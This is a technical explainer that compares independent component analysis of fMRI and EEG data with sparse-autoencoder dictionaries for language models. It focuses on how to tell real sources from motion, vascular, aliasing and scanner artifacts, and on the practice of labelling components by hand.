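# Telling artifacts from genuine features in brain-imaging components and in neural-network dictionaries

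## ICA components, dictionary features and three meanings of "artifact"

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method that splits a recording of many overlapping processes into separate parts, without needing a description of them in advance. Brain researchers have used it since the 1990s on scans and scalp recordings, where brain activity is mixed with the effects of head movement, heartbeat and the equipment itself. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small artificial neural network that splits the internal activity of another network, usually a language model, into parts that people hope to understand.

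Neither method labels the parts it produces, so a person or a program has to judge which ones reflect something real and worth keeping and which are artifacts. Imaging researchers have been making that judgement for about 25 years and have built guides, classifiers and checks for it. Researchers who work with SAEs have only a few years of practice, and they have tens of thousands of parts to judge at a time.

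### What an fMRI scan and an EEG recording contain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons become active, nearby vessels deliver more oxygen than the neurons use. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, report that blood flow rises by 30–50% but oxygen consumption by only 10–15%. The surplus oxygen lowers the region's level of deoxygenated haemoglobin, which disturbs the scanner's magnetic field, so the region's image brightens slightly. This brightening is the blood oxygenation level-dependent (BOLD) signal. It peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity and is typically 0.6–0.8% of the baseline brightness. It follows a region's input and local processing more closely than it follows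 the firing of the region's neurons.

A scan is a series of images of the whole brain, each divided into small cubes called voxels. In the ten-minute scans of *ICA-based artefact removal and accelerated fMRI acquisition* (Griffanti, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues, 2014), one imaging sequence produced 200 images with 3 mm voxels, and a faster one produced 460 images with 2 mm voxels. Each voxel therefore has a time series of a few hundred numbers, in which the change of interest is below one per cent. Small head movements can easily produce larger changes. Breathing alters the carbon dioxide in the blood, which widens vessels and shifts the BOLD signal across the entire brain.

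Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical potentials from electrodes on the scalp. It is much faster than fMRI, but each channel mixes signals from several sources. According to *Cortical substrates and functional correlates of auditory deviance processing deficits in schizophrenia*, currents from a patch of cortex of about one square centimetre spread through the tissue to nearly all the electrodes. Eye movements and muscles also add currents. ICA is now routine for EEG data. For example, the dataset behind *ICLabel* (2019), an automatic labelling tool, covers more than 200,000 components from over 6,000 recordings.

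### Spatial ICA

Salimi-Khorshidi, Douaud and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic denoising of functional MRI data*, write the model for one fMRI scan as

Y = AM + E

Y holds the data, with one row for each of the T images and one column for each of the V voxels. Each of the K rows of M is a spatial map, with one number per voxel showing how strongly that voxel takes part. Each of the K columns of A is a time course, with one number per image showing the map's strength at that point in the scan. A component is one row of M paired with the matching column of A. E is the remainder, assumed to be unstructured noise such as the scanner's thermal noise.

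The word "noise" can refer to E or to a type of component, and the two are easy to confuse. Noise components, like all components, are part of AM. They reflect head motion, physiology or the scanner, whereas signal components reflect neural activity.

The equation alone does not determine A and M, because for any invertible K × K matrix R, AR⁻¹ and RM have the same product as A and M. ICA resolves this ambiguity by requiring the maps to be statistically independent. Two maps are independent if knowing a random voxel's value in one gives no information about its value in the other.

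In practice the software first runs a principal component analysis, keeps the K strongest patterns in the data, and rescales them so that they are uncorrelated and equally strong. It then rotates this set until the resulting maps are as independent as it can make them. FastICA, one of the two most common algorithms, does so by looking for maps whose values are distributed as little like a bell curve as possible. The reasoning is that adding independent quantities together pushes their distribution towards a bell curve, so the least bell-shaped combinations are likely to be the unmixed ones. The other common algorithm, Infomax, works through a measure of shared information. Neither can separate two sources that are both Gaussian, that is, bell-shaped. ("Source" here means a process or variable actually present in the data, whether or not a method recovers it.)

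*A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation* distinguishes spatial ICA, which imposes independence on the maps, from temporal ICA, which imposes it on the time courses. fMRI researchers nearly always use spatial ICA because a scan has far more voxels than images and ICA needs many samples.

K, the number of components, is small. Varoquaux, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *ICA-Based Sparse Features Recovery from fMRI Datasets*, reduced scans of 820 images to 40 components each. In *ICA-based artifact removal diminishes scan site differences in multi-center resting-state fMRI*, English scans gave 36 components on average and Dutch scans 44. An automatic classifier marked 24 and 32 of these as noise, which left about 13 signal components at each site. Most of the components ICA finds in a scan are therefore noise that researchers want to remove. K is also partly a choice.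 Griffanti, Douaud and colleagues (2017) point out in *Hand classification of fMRI ICA noise components* that with a different K, one brain network may split into several components, or two may merge into one.

### Activations, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model turns every token into a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. The usual motivation for SAEs is that a single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts.

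The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, who credit the idea to Elhage and colleagues, state it as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

x is an activation with n entries. Each f is a direction in the same n-dimensional space and stands for something the model represents. Each a is a strength, zero or positive. There are many more directions than dimensions (m is much larger than n), so the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another and must interfere a little. This interference is tolerable because almost all the strengths are zero for any one token.

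An SAE tries to recover the directions and the strengths from a large collection of activations. It has two halves. The encoder computes the strengths, z = ReLU(Wx + b), where W and b are learned numbers and ReLU replaces every negative value by zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from them, x̂ = Dz + c. Each column of D is a decoder vector, the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. A feature is that direction together with its activations across tokens (many papers call it a latent), and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, averaged over tokens:

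‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the feature strengths to penalize using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly. TopK keeps only the k strongest features for each token, while BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so some tokens can have more active features than others.

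A toy case with three dimensions and five features shows the arithmetic. Let the decoder vectors be (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8), (0, 0.8, −0.6), (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, −1, 0), and let the activation be x = (2.1, 1.8, 2.3). Suppose the encoder scores each feature by multiplying its vector with x entry by entry and adding up. The scores are 2.1, 2.92, 0.06, 0.58 and −1.8. A TopK encoder with k = 2 keeps the two highest and sets the others to zero. The decoder then returns

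2.1 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.92 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.10, 1.75, 2.34)

which is very close to x. Adding 0.06 of the third feature would make the match exact, but the limit of two rules it out. If people had labelled the two active features "legal terms" and "plural nouns", they would read the token as a plural legal term. Nothing in the arithmetic depends on whether those labels are right.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 features, 32 times the number of activation dimensions, and allowed 80 to 320 features to be active per token. Researchers usually measure an SAE's success by explained variance, the share of variation in the original activations that the reconstruction reproduces. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation.

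### How closely the two methods are related

ICA and dictionary learning both reconstruct data as a weighted sum of directions learned without labels. They correspond most closely when each fMRI voxel is treated as a sample of T numbers, just as each token is a sample of n numbers. A component's time course then corresponds to a decoder vector, and its spatial map corresponds to a feature's activations.

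| | Spatial ICA of an fMRI scan | SAE on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | a voxel, with T numbers | a token, with n numbers |
| Direction | time course (column of A) | decoder vector (column of D) |
| Strengths across samples | spatial map (row of M) | the feature's activations |
| Number of units | fewer than T, e.g. 40 for 820 images | more than n, e.g. 73,728 for 2,304 dimensions |
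| What selects the solution | independence of the maps | few active features per token |
| Sign of the strengths | positive or negative | zero or positive |

The largest practical difference between ICA and an SAE is the number of units. When ICA has fewer components than time points, each voxel has a single best set of map values once the time courses are known. When an SAE has more features than dimensions, countless combinations of features can reconstruct the same activation exactly, and sparsity is the only basis for choosing among them. An SAE therefore has more ways to reconstruct the data well from the wrong features.

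The row on what selects the solution may overstate the contrast. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued that FastICA and Infomax succeed on brain scans because the maps are sparse, with few active voxels each. They drew two overlapping rectangles on a grid to represent active brain regions, mixed them, and ran both algorithms on the mixtures. The rectangles covered 15% and 20% of the grid, and 20% of the smaller one lay inside the larger, which made the two independent. With one choice of brightness values, both algorithms failed, and each output showed a ghost of the other rectangle. When the researchers slid the rectangles apart, which made them dependent, both algorithms succeeded. With rectangles covering only 4% and 5% of the grid, both succeeded at every position.

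Daubechies and colleagues then ran a corresponding experiment on people. Three volunteers watched flashing checkerboard wedges, and the researchers varied the overlap so that the two patterns of brain activity were independent at one setting and dependent at the others. Independence made little difference to how well the algorithms did, but in most cases they did better when the active region was a smaller share of the voxels under analysis.

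There is also an algebraic link. Suppose that map values u have a probability proportional to exp(−α|u|^γ), a family of distributions that suits both algorithms when γ is not 2, and that the data carry Gaussian noise of variance σ². The most probable maps are then those that minimise

Σ|Y − AM|² / 2σ² + α Σ|M|^γ

For γ = 1, this expression is a squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, the same form as the SAE loss. The link is between the methods' assumptions, since FastICA and Infomax do not minimise this expression. Daubechies and colleagues said only that it "may explain" the two algorithms' success with sparse components.

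Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, rejected the conclusion. In ICA a source is the whole map, including the background. The medium-sized rectangles produced maps whose values clustered around two peaks, with tails about as heavy as a bell curve's, while the standard algorithms are designed for one peak and heavy tails. In new simulations with independent sources, a more flexible algorithm separated those maps without trouble. The standard algorithms did best when the rectangle was very large, which is close to the least sparse case. On an error scale where anything under 0.1 is good, FastICA scored 0.018 for the very large rectangle and 0.15 for the medium ones, and Infomax scored 0.009 and 0.74.

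This reply refutes the claim that the algorithms select for sparsity instead of independence, at least as far as the simulations supported it. However, Calhoun and colleagues did not repeat the checkerboard experiment, and the very large rectangle is a weaker counterexample than it looks. When a rectangle fills nearly the whole grid, subtracting the average, as fMRI researchers typically do before ICA, again leaves most values near zero and a few, now the background voxels, far from it. Calhoun and colleagues themselves note that sparsity depends on where zero is set.

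Varoquaux and colleagues had already written that, on data from sparse sources, "ICA amounts to sparse coding", and this claim still holds after the exchange. Brain networks fit the sparsity condition fairly well, but artifacts may not. Calhoun and colleagues mention that some artifacts in real scans have the two-peaked or light-tailed distributions that the standard algorithms handle badly, and Varoquaux and colleagues found components from blood flow or movement to be fragmented and diffuse. ICA is therefore least similar to SAEs when it comes to artifacts, the components that imaging researchers most want to catch.

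### Three things called artifacts

In brain imaging, an artifact usually comes from a real event, such as a head movement or a heartbeat. Griffanti and colleagues, in their guide to hand classification, define a noise component as one that characterises the effect of such an event. By that definition, the decomposition has succeeded when a component follows head motion and nothing else. ICA has correctly recovered an unwanted source, which is really in the data but which the researcher removes because the study is about something else.

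A fitting artifact is a component or feature that the method produces and that matches no single source. The ghosted rectangles are an example, since each output contained parts of both originals. Korznikov and colleagues looked for the same failure in SAEs, using artificial data with a known right answer. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

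When all the directions were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200 true directions (a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, which is closer to what SAEs show on real text, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct its input well even when most of its features are fitting artifacts. These results don't show how many features in a real dictionary are fitting artifacts, because nobody knows a language model's true directions, and they are unlikely to be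 random.

The third problem is that people can describe a unit wrongly. A feature can match a direction that the model uses and still have a false label, such as "legal terms" for a feature that responds to any formal prose. The association behind the label may also be due to chance. Someone who compares two sets of texts across 73,728 features, with a threshold that lets through one unrelated feature in a thousand, should expect about 74 hits even if no feature truly differs between the sets.

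False labels occur in imaging too. A scanner that takes one image every two or three seconds samples the heartbeat too slowly, so the pulse can show up as a slow fluctuation that people mistake for neural activity. *A Toolbox and Crowdsourcing Platform for Automatic Labeling of Independent Components* reports that expert labels for the same EEG components can differ substantially, and when two experts contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

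Much of the worry about SAEs concerns fitting artifacts and false labels. Software reads a language model's activations directly, so no scanner or head movement can distort them. A feature might still follow something real but uninteresting, such as a token's position in the text, which would be the closest equivalent of a head-motion component. Labels are a particular concern because researchers usually get them through automatic interpretation, in which a language model describes a feature and a score records how well the description predicts the feature's activations. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values scored 0.87 on this test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. So a description can predict when a feature is active without showing that training found anything the model uses.

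A component can also combine these faults. Griffanti and colleagues, in their study of artifact removal, warn that noise components can share variance with components that carry brain networks. Such a component contains an unwanted source and also reflects a failure to separate that source from a wanted one, so the label "noise" is only partly accurate.

The available tests differ in which of these problems they can detect. Characteristic signs, hand labels and classifiers trained on those labels separate wanted from unwanted sources, but they mostly presuppose that the component matches a source. Repeating the decomposition from a new starting point can expose a fitting artifact that depended on the old one. It doesn't expose head motion, which recurs because the head really moved, or a false label, which recurs with its feature. Random controls show what score a test gives when there is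 nothing to find, so they help identify chance associations and descriptions that would fit almost anything. Removing a component or feature and measuring the effect can show whether it contributes to an outcome, but even a large contribution doesn't show that its name is right.

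## How motion, blood vessels and the scanner show up in brain components

People who classify fMRI components as signal or artifact look at each component's spatial map, time course and power spectrum. The power spectrum shows how much of the time course's variation occurs at each frequency, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. A wave that repeats every 20 seconds has a frequency of 0.05 Hz. Viewing software usually shows the map as clusters of neighbouring voxels whose values exceed a threshold, typically a z-value of 2 to 3 (z compares a voxel's value with the unexplained noise in that voxel). Raising the threshold shrinks each cluster towards its peak, and the peak's position often determines the classification.

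Griffanti and colleagues describe a typical signal component as a few large clusters that peak in grey matter, the tissue that holds most of the neurons' cell bodies. Its time course oscillates fairly regularly, without sudden jumps, and its spectrum has a strong peak between 0.01 and 0.1 Hz. The slow blood response smooths out faster changes, but the upper limit isn't sharp. According to *Exploring functional connectivity at different timescales with multivariate mode decomposition*, neural activity contributes up to about 0.2 Hz.

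### Head motion

When the head moves, voxels at the edge of the brain end up partly or wholly outside it, and their brightness changes abruptly. So the map of a motion component shows a ring or crescent around the brain, or stripes near the border of the image if the scan covers the head tightly. Its time course jumps or drifts with the realignment parameters, the three shifts and three rotations that software estimates for each image to line the images up.

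Lining up the images doesn't undo all the effects of motion. The scanner excites the head in thin slices, and a slice's brightness depends partly on how long ago the scanner last excited the same tissue. If the head moves across the slices, some tissue is excited again too early or too late. *dStripe*, a paper on correcting slice artifacts in another kind of MRI, puts the resulting changes at 3–7% of image brightness, several times the size of the BOLD signal.

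Breathing also moves the head. According to *Physiological and motion signatures in static and time-varying functional connectivity*, chest movement passes through the neck and makes the head nod, and air entering the lungs disturbs the magnetic field enough to make a still head appear to move. In *Studying the Spatial Distribution of Physiological Effects on BOLD Signals*, Tong and Frederick (2014) scanned nine people, taking an image every 0.4 seconds, and mapped the voxels that fluctuated strongly at each person's breathing frequency. These voxels formed full circles near the top of the head and, lower down, half-circles around the front and back of the brain, as up-and-down movement and nodding would produce.

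Motion has no characteristic frequency. Tong and Frederick filtered their data into a slow band, a breathing band and a heartbeat band, and ran ICA on each. The same ring-shaped components appeared in all three, and also in a fourth band between breathing and heartbeat (0.4–0.8 Hz), probably because a sudden jump contains a broad range of frequencies. If a component's map is a ring, a spectral peak in the neural band therefore doesn't rule out motion.

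### Arteries, fluid and veins

Each heartbeat sends a pressure wave through the arteries, which shifts the surrounding tissue and changes local blood volume. An arterial component follows the large vessels at the base of the brain and their main branches. Its spectrum peaks near 1 Hz if the scanner takes images fast enough to capture the pulse.

Cerebrospinal fluid surrounds the brain and fills the cavities inside it (the ventricles). It pulses with the heartbeat, at about 1 Hz, and with the breath, at about 0.3 Hz. The maps of components that capture this pulsing cover the ventricles, the narrow channels between them and the fluid around the cortex. Arteries run through some of the same spaces, so a rater can't always tell whether the fluid or an artery produced a cluster.

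Veins are harder to recognise because their time courses and spectra can look just like those of neural signal. The most common example is the sagittal sinus, a large vein that runs along the midline over the top of the head from front to back. ICA may split it into several components. Small veins beside the ventricles may also produce components, which researchers often call "white matter" components after the neighbouring tissue. Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues concluded that a map of the major veins may be the only way to identify some of these venous components.

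Blood carries slow fluctuations of its own. Tong and Frederick removed everything above 0.2 Hz from their data, including the heartbeat and breathing, and still found components in the veins, arteries, ventricles and white matter. The vein and white-matter patterns did not appear in the breathing and heartbeat bands. The researchers attribute them to oscillations of roughly 0.1 Hz that travel with the blood. They had earlier recorded such oscillations in fingertips and toes, and found that the oscillations there resembled the brain's BOLD signal with a time delay. The origin of these oscillations is unclear.

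Filtering helped. Of 35 components, Tong and Frederick judged 15 to be physiological before filtering and nine afterwards. The study was small and they sorted the components by eye, but it shows that faster scanning can't solve the whole problem, because some vascular fluctuations are as slow as neural signal.

### Aliasing

Other vascular fluctuations look slow only because the scanner samples them too rarely. Suppose a heart beats at 1.05 Hz, or 63 times a minute, and the scanner takes an image every 2 seconds. The heart completes 2.1 beats between images. The two whole beats don't show up in the images, so each image shows the pulse a tenth of a cycle further along than the last. The recorded pulse therefore takes ten images, or 20 seconds, to complete one cycle, and it appears as a wave at 0.05 Hz, in the middle of the neural band.

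This effect is called aliasing. The general rule is

apparent frequency = |f − n/TR|

where f is the true frequency, TR is the time between images, and n is the whole number that makes the result smallest. A scan records a frequency correctly only if it is below 1/(2 × TR). With an image every 0.72 seconds, the limit is 0.69 Hz, so the 1.05 Hz pulse still folds down, but only to 0.34 Hz, well outside the neural band. The rule gives the following apparent frequencies for breathing and for two heart rates:

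| True frequency | TR = 3 s | TR = 2 s | TR = 0.72 s | TR = 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing, 0.30 Hz | 0.03 Hz | 0.20 Hz | 0.30 Hz | 0.30 Hz |
| Heart, 1.05 Hz (63 beats a minute) | 0.05 Hz | 0.05 Hz | 0.34 Hz | 1.05 Hz |
| Heart, 1.35 Hz (81 beats a minute) | 0.02 Hz | 0.15 Hz | 0.04 Hz | 1.15 Hz |

The bottom row shows that a short TR is not always safe. At 0.72 seconds, a heart rate between about 77 and 89 beats a minute aliases to below 0.1 Hz. At 3 seconds, the neural band takes up more than half of the frequencies the scan can represent, so an alias from any source is likely to fall inside it.

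Measurements match this arithmetic. *An fMRI approach to assess intracranial arterial-to-venous cardiac pulse delay in aging* reports cardiac aliasing at a sampling interval of 0.726 seconds but not at 0.363 seconds in the same 36 scans. *HyPER*, a study of brain pulsations, notes that conventional scans typically take more than 0.8 seconds per image even with acceleration, and that the aliased heartbeat can badly obscure slower signals in large vessels. The effect may be modest elsewhere. *Sampling Rate Effects on Resting State fMRI Metrics* found the strongest mixing of heartbeat and breathing at sampling intervals of 1–2 seconds, mostly near the fluid spaces in the centre of the brain. This mixing had little effect on measured connections between cortical regions.

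### Artifacts from the scanner

Susceptibility artifacts arise because air and tissue respond differently to a magnetic field, which makes the field vary sharply near the sinuses and ear canals. As Koc and colleagues explain, the hydrogen nuclei inside one voxel then fall out of phase, and the voxel's signal can drop almost to zero. The regions above the eyes and at the bottom of the temporal lobes lose the most signal. Because head movement changes the pattern of the field, the area of signal loss also changes during the scan, and ICA can extract this change as a component. The component's map peaks where the image has lost signal and, in unblurred data, often mixes strongly positive and negative voxels. Its time course can be slow enough to be mistaken for neural signal.

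Multiband acceleration leaves a more distinctive pattern. To save time, the scanner excites several slices at once and computationally separates their signals afterwards. In a scan with 64 slices and an acceleration factor of 4, the slices excited together are 16 apart. A multiband component appears in these evenly spaced slices, which look like stripes from the side. Its time course may be slow or may have spikes that coincide with head movements.

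Tubiolo, Williams and Van Snellenberg (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of a Simultaneous Multi‐Slice fMRI Artifact*, tested whether slices acquired together share a signal that they should not. They compared each slice's correlation with the slices acquired at the same time to its correlation with those slices' immediate neighbours, which are a good control because they contain almost the same anatomy. In unprocessed resting scans from 25 people, the correlation was 0.41 higher for the slices acquired together. No biological process could link distant slices in this pattern, and it also appeared in phantoms, the fluid- or gel-filled balls used to test scanners. An ICA-based cleaning program reduced the excess to 0.18.

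Signal changes from blinking can also leak from the eyes into distant slices. In *Inter-slice leakage and intra-slice aliasing in simultaneous multi-slice echo-planar images*, McNabb, Lindner and colleagues (2020) used the scanner settings to calculate where the leaked signal should appear. They then asked volunteers to alternate between forceful blinking and rest. In the four people analysed for this test, the signal fluctuated more during forceful blinking at every predicted position, but not in two control regions. ICA-based motion correction had little effect on the artifact. Both studies suggest that an artifact may not end up in components that a rater can remove, even when its pattern is well understood.

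Hardware faults vary more, but their most frequent sign is a map of alternating positive and negative stripes, with a rapid, irregular time course that no bodily process would produce. If the scanner hasn't settled when recording begins, a component may show a spike in the first images and a map over the fluid spaces. In very strong scanners, poorly suppressed signal from the fat around the eyes may appear as two bright spots low in the brain.

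*An fMRI dataset for whole-body somatotopic mapping in humans* uses a similar catalogue, sorting the artifact components of 372 scans into nine categories, including one for artifacts of unclear origin. Griffanti and colleagues also have a category for unclassified noise, which covers components with typical signs of noise but no identifiable cause.

### Components that are easy to confuse

The sagittal sinus passes close to the visual cortex at the back of the brain, and both fluctuate slowly, so the spectrum doesn't help to separate them. A side view usually does, because it shows the vein continuing up towards the top of the head, whereas a visual component stays in the grey matter at the back. If the vein component covers only the lower part of the sinus, raising the threshold usually distinguishes the two, since a vein component peaks outside the brain tissue and a visual component peaks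 inside it, often on both sides.

A component's spatial map can be misleading in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Branches of the middle cerebral artery run through the fold, so an arterial component can appear to lie in grey matter. The spectrum is a better guide, because an arterial component has a high-frequency peak. Clusters along other arteries also help identify it. But at a TR of 2 or 3 seconds, the pulse may alias into the neural frequency band, and the rater then has to rely on anatomy. In an example that Griffanti and colleagues recorded with a TR of 0.735 seconds, raising the map's threshold from 2.3 to 3 confirmed that its peaks were outside the grey matter. They warn that blurring the images before ICA would probably have hidden this.

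The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, is close to the air-filled sinuses. A susceptibility component there can look genuine on a detailed anatomical image because its clusters overlap real grey matter. Raters therefore overlay the component's map on the average of the functional images, which shows the area of signal loss. If the peak falls inside that area, the component is probably an artifact. A time course that follows the realignment parameters is further evidence, because nodding changes the area of signal loss.

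Some components remain ambiguous even with extra views. The deep grey-matter structures are next to the ventricles, and the cerebellum is next to large veins, so a component there may cover both grey matter and a vein. Griffanti and colleagues also show a component that combines a well-known brain network with what is probably a vein.

### The equivalent signs in EEG

EEG raters use the same kinds of evidence. Instead of a map of the brain, they have a scalp map, which shows how strongly a component appears at each electrode. They can also fit a dipole to it, a theoretical source with a positive and a negative end, and calculate where in the head it would have to be. The tutorial for ICLabel gives these signs:

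| Source | Scalp map | Time course | Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | fits a dipole inside the brain, usually with under 15% of the map unexplained | often a consistent response to repeated stimuli | falls with frequency, with a peak between 5 and 30 Hz, most often at 10 Hz |
| Eyes | source near the eyes | spikes for blinks, steps for sideways glances | mostly below 5 Hz |
| Muscle | concentrated in a small area, source outside the skull | bursts of activity | mostly above 20 Hz |
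| Heart | nearly even gradient across the head, because the source is far away | regular heartbeat pattern, about once a second | no peaks |
| Mains electricity | uninformative | may come and go | sharp peak at 50 or 60 Hz |
| Bad channel | almost entirely one electrode | large or persistent disturbances | falls smoothly with frequency |

A bad channel and a muscle can have very similar scalp maps, but their spectra differ because only the muscle has strong high-frequency power.

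According to the tutorial, most components should fall into an additional category called "other". ICA produces as many EEG components as there are electrodes, usually far more than there are separable sources. Many of the surplus components are mixtures or noise, so they resemble what the previous section called fitting artifacts. They may still have one convincing sign. For example, a mixture containing some brain activity can show a weak 10 Hz peak even though its scalp map fits no single source.

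### Why the signs work

The signs rely on facts that ICA does not use. If someone shuffled the positions of the voxels, ICA would return the same components with shuffled maps, and the order of the images makes no difference either. The calculation uses no information about the location of grey matter, the speed of the heartbeat or the slices that the scanner excited together. So when a component traces a vein from one end of the head to the other, that is good evidence that ICA has recovered a real source, because a chance mixture would be very unlikely to have that shape.

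Some processing steps weaken this argument. Blurring the images before ICA merges small clusters into large ones, so the size of a component's clusters depends partly on how much the researcher blurred the images. Filtering the data before ICA also affects the spectrum.

The signs are better at ruling out neural activity than at confirming it. Neurons can't produce stripes in every sixteenth slice, and a peak inside a large vein is hard to attribute to cortical activity. Neural activity should appear as slow fluctuation in grey matter, but oscillations that travel with the blood can look like that too. What counts as normal also depends on the person. An acute stroke can change how blood vessels respond, and infants' brains differ from adults' in image contrast, structure and function, so raters can't simply apply signs learned from healthy adults to either group.

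Researchers have much less outside knowledge of this kind about language models. In brain imaging, they can expect meaningful signals to lie in grey matter and to follow the slow blood response, but they have no equivalent constraints on where a language model's features should lie or how they can behave.

### Brain-wide confounds

Spatial ICA never separates some unwanted signals into their own components, such as the brain-wide BOLD shifts that breathing causes by changing carbon dioxide levels. Griffanti and colleagues write that spatial ICA is "mathematically unable to see global confounds" of this sort. If a fluctuation affected every voxel equally, its map would be flat, with no spatial pattern for ICA to separate.

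Real brain-wide fluctuations are stronger in grey matter, but this doesn't solve the problem. Let g(t) be such a fluctuation and b(v) its strength in voxel v. The maps of the brain networks, m₁ to m_K, together cover much of the grey matter, so a weighted sum of them, Σ cₖmₖ(v), may come close to b(v). If it matches exactly, the data are

Σ aₖ(t)mₖ(v) + g(t)b(v) = Σ [aₖ(t) + cₖg(t)] mₖ(v)

The right-hand side contains only the network maps, so ICA can reproduce the data without a component for g. The fluctuation then becomes part of the networks' time courses. Each component still has a map in grey matter and a slow time course, so a rater would keep it. But the time courses now share g, which makes the networks look more strongly connected than they are.

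*The efficacy of resting-state fMRI denoising pipelines for motion correction* cites an analysis in which ICA-based cleaning failed to remove brain-wide fluctuations linked to breathing. They disappeared only after global signal regression, which subtracts whatever each voxel shares with the average of the whole brain. This step is controversial because some of that average may be neural, but *Global signal regression reduces connectivity patterns related to physiological signals* found that it did not alter the connectivity patterns associated with EEG, which suggests that the loss of neural signal may be limited. Griffanti and colleagues prefer partial correlation, which measures the link between two networks after accounting for what they share with the other networks.

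Temporal ICA is another option because it doesn't require independent maps, but it needs many images. Golestani and Chen (2022), in *Performance of Temporal and Spatial Independent Component Analysis*, give a rule of thumb that 20 components require about 800 images. They took 1,950 images of each of 19 people while recording heartbeat, breathing and carbon dioxide, then compared temporal and spatial ICA. Temporal ICA dealt better with the physiological effects and spatial ICA with whole-brain motion, judging by the brain connections that remained after cleaning. They suggest using each method for the noise it handles best.

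Pooling scans from many people is another way to obtain enough images. *Systematic cross-sectional age-associations in global fMRI signal topography* first ran spatial ICA on 601 scans and removed 39 of the 125 components as noise. It then joined the cleaned time courses end to end, which gave 239,799 time points, and ran temporal ICA on them. It classed 19 of the 75 new components as noise, including some with the striped bands of head motion.

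## Labelling components by hand

Raters have to decide in what order to check these signs and what to do when they conflict. Griffanti and colleagues wrote their guide to settle both questions. Researchers also use hand labels to train and test automatic classifiers, so the software can reproduce mistakes that raters make consistently.

### The order of checks

The guide gives most weight to the spatial map, then the time course, then the power spectrum. In practice a rater works through these steps:

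1. View the map at the usual threshold, and check for a few large clusters in grey matter.
2. Raise the threshold to find the peaks, then lower it. As the threshold falls, the clusters of a brain network spread along the grey matter, and a matching cluster sometimes appears in the other half of the brain. Noise clusters stay small or spread into other tissue.
3. Repeat this in all three viewing planes, because a cluster can follow the grey matter in one plane and cut across it in another.
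4. Look for sudden jumps in the time course, and compare them with the head-motion record.
5. Check that the spectrum has more power at low frequencies than at high ones.

A component with mostly negative clusters can be as genuine as one with positive clusters, because reversing the signs of both the map and the time course leaves their product unchanged. A signal component also doesn't have to match a published brain network. If a map is too speckled to judge, the rater can blur a copy for display without affecting the decomposition. Raters for the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-mapping study, also viewed the maps on a model of the cortical surface, which signal components follow more consistently than noise components.

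A correlation with head motion is not enough to label a component an artifact. In *Time Course Based Artifact Identification for Independent Components of Resting-State fMRI*, Rummel, Verma and colleagues (2013) show two volunteers in whom the time course of the default mode network, a well-established set of regions that is active at rest, correlated significantly with the realignment parameters, which estimate head motion. Jumps in a component's time course that coincide with sudden movements are better evidence of an artifact.

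Even jumps do not always mean that a component is an artifact. *The developing Human Connectome Project (dHCP) automated resting-state functional processing framework* reports that signal components in newborns' scans often contain jumps left over from head motion. The project's rater therefore did not exclude components for having jumps.

### The earlier procedure and the time it takes

Kelly, Alexopoulos and colleagues published an earlier procedure in *Visual inspection of independent components* (2010) because few papers described in detail how to inspect components. Their raters decide mainly from the map, and use the time course and spectrum only when the map leaves them in doubt and the component is probably at least 90% noise. The procedure also gives raters the proportions of above-threshold voxels in grey matter, white matter, fluid and the edge of the brain. Griffanti and colleagues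 consider these proportions useful for comparing components within a dataset, but know of no cut-off that works for every dataset.

Griffanti and colleagues agree that the map matters most, but they want raters to check all three kinds of evidence every time. This seems safer, because the map of an arterial component in the insula can be misleading.

Kelly and colleagues estimate that a rater can process dozens of scans in a few hours. *An automated method for identifying artifact in independent component analysis* cites their figure of about 37 minutes per 100 components, or 22 seconds each. At that speed, the first estimate is realistic only if each scan has about 30 components. Raters labelled 86 datasets with 250 components each for *A naturalistic neuroimaging database for understanding the brain using ecological stimuli*, which contains scans of people watching films. This would take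 about 130 hours at the same speed.

Automatic classifiers reduce hand labelling but don't eliminate it. FMRIB, the Oxford centre that develops one of the main classifiers, strongly recommends that major studies train it on their own data. *An evaluation of the efficacy of single-echo and multi-echo fMRI denoising strategies* compared two types of fMRI data that each needed their own training set, so raters labelled scans from the same 20 people once for each type.

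### "Innocent until proven guilty"

Griffanti and colleagues tell raters to keep a component unless it is clearly an artifact, a rule they call "innocent until proven guilty". They consider removing neural signal a worse mistake than keeping noise, because removed signal is unavailable to later analysis, while the damage from remaining noise may still be limited, for example by using partial correlation.

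Removing a component that is exactly 90% noise, the figure used in the earlier procedure, discards one part of signal for every nine parts of noise.

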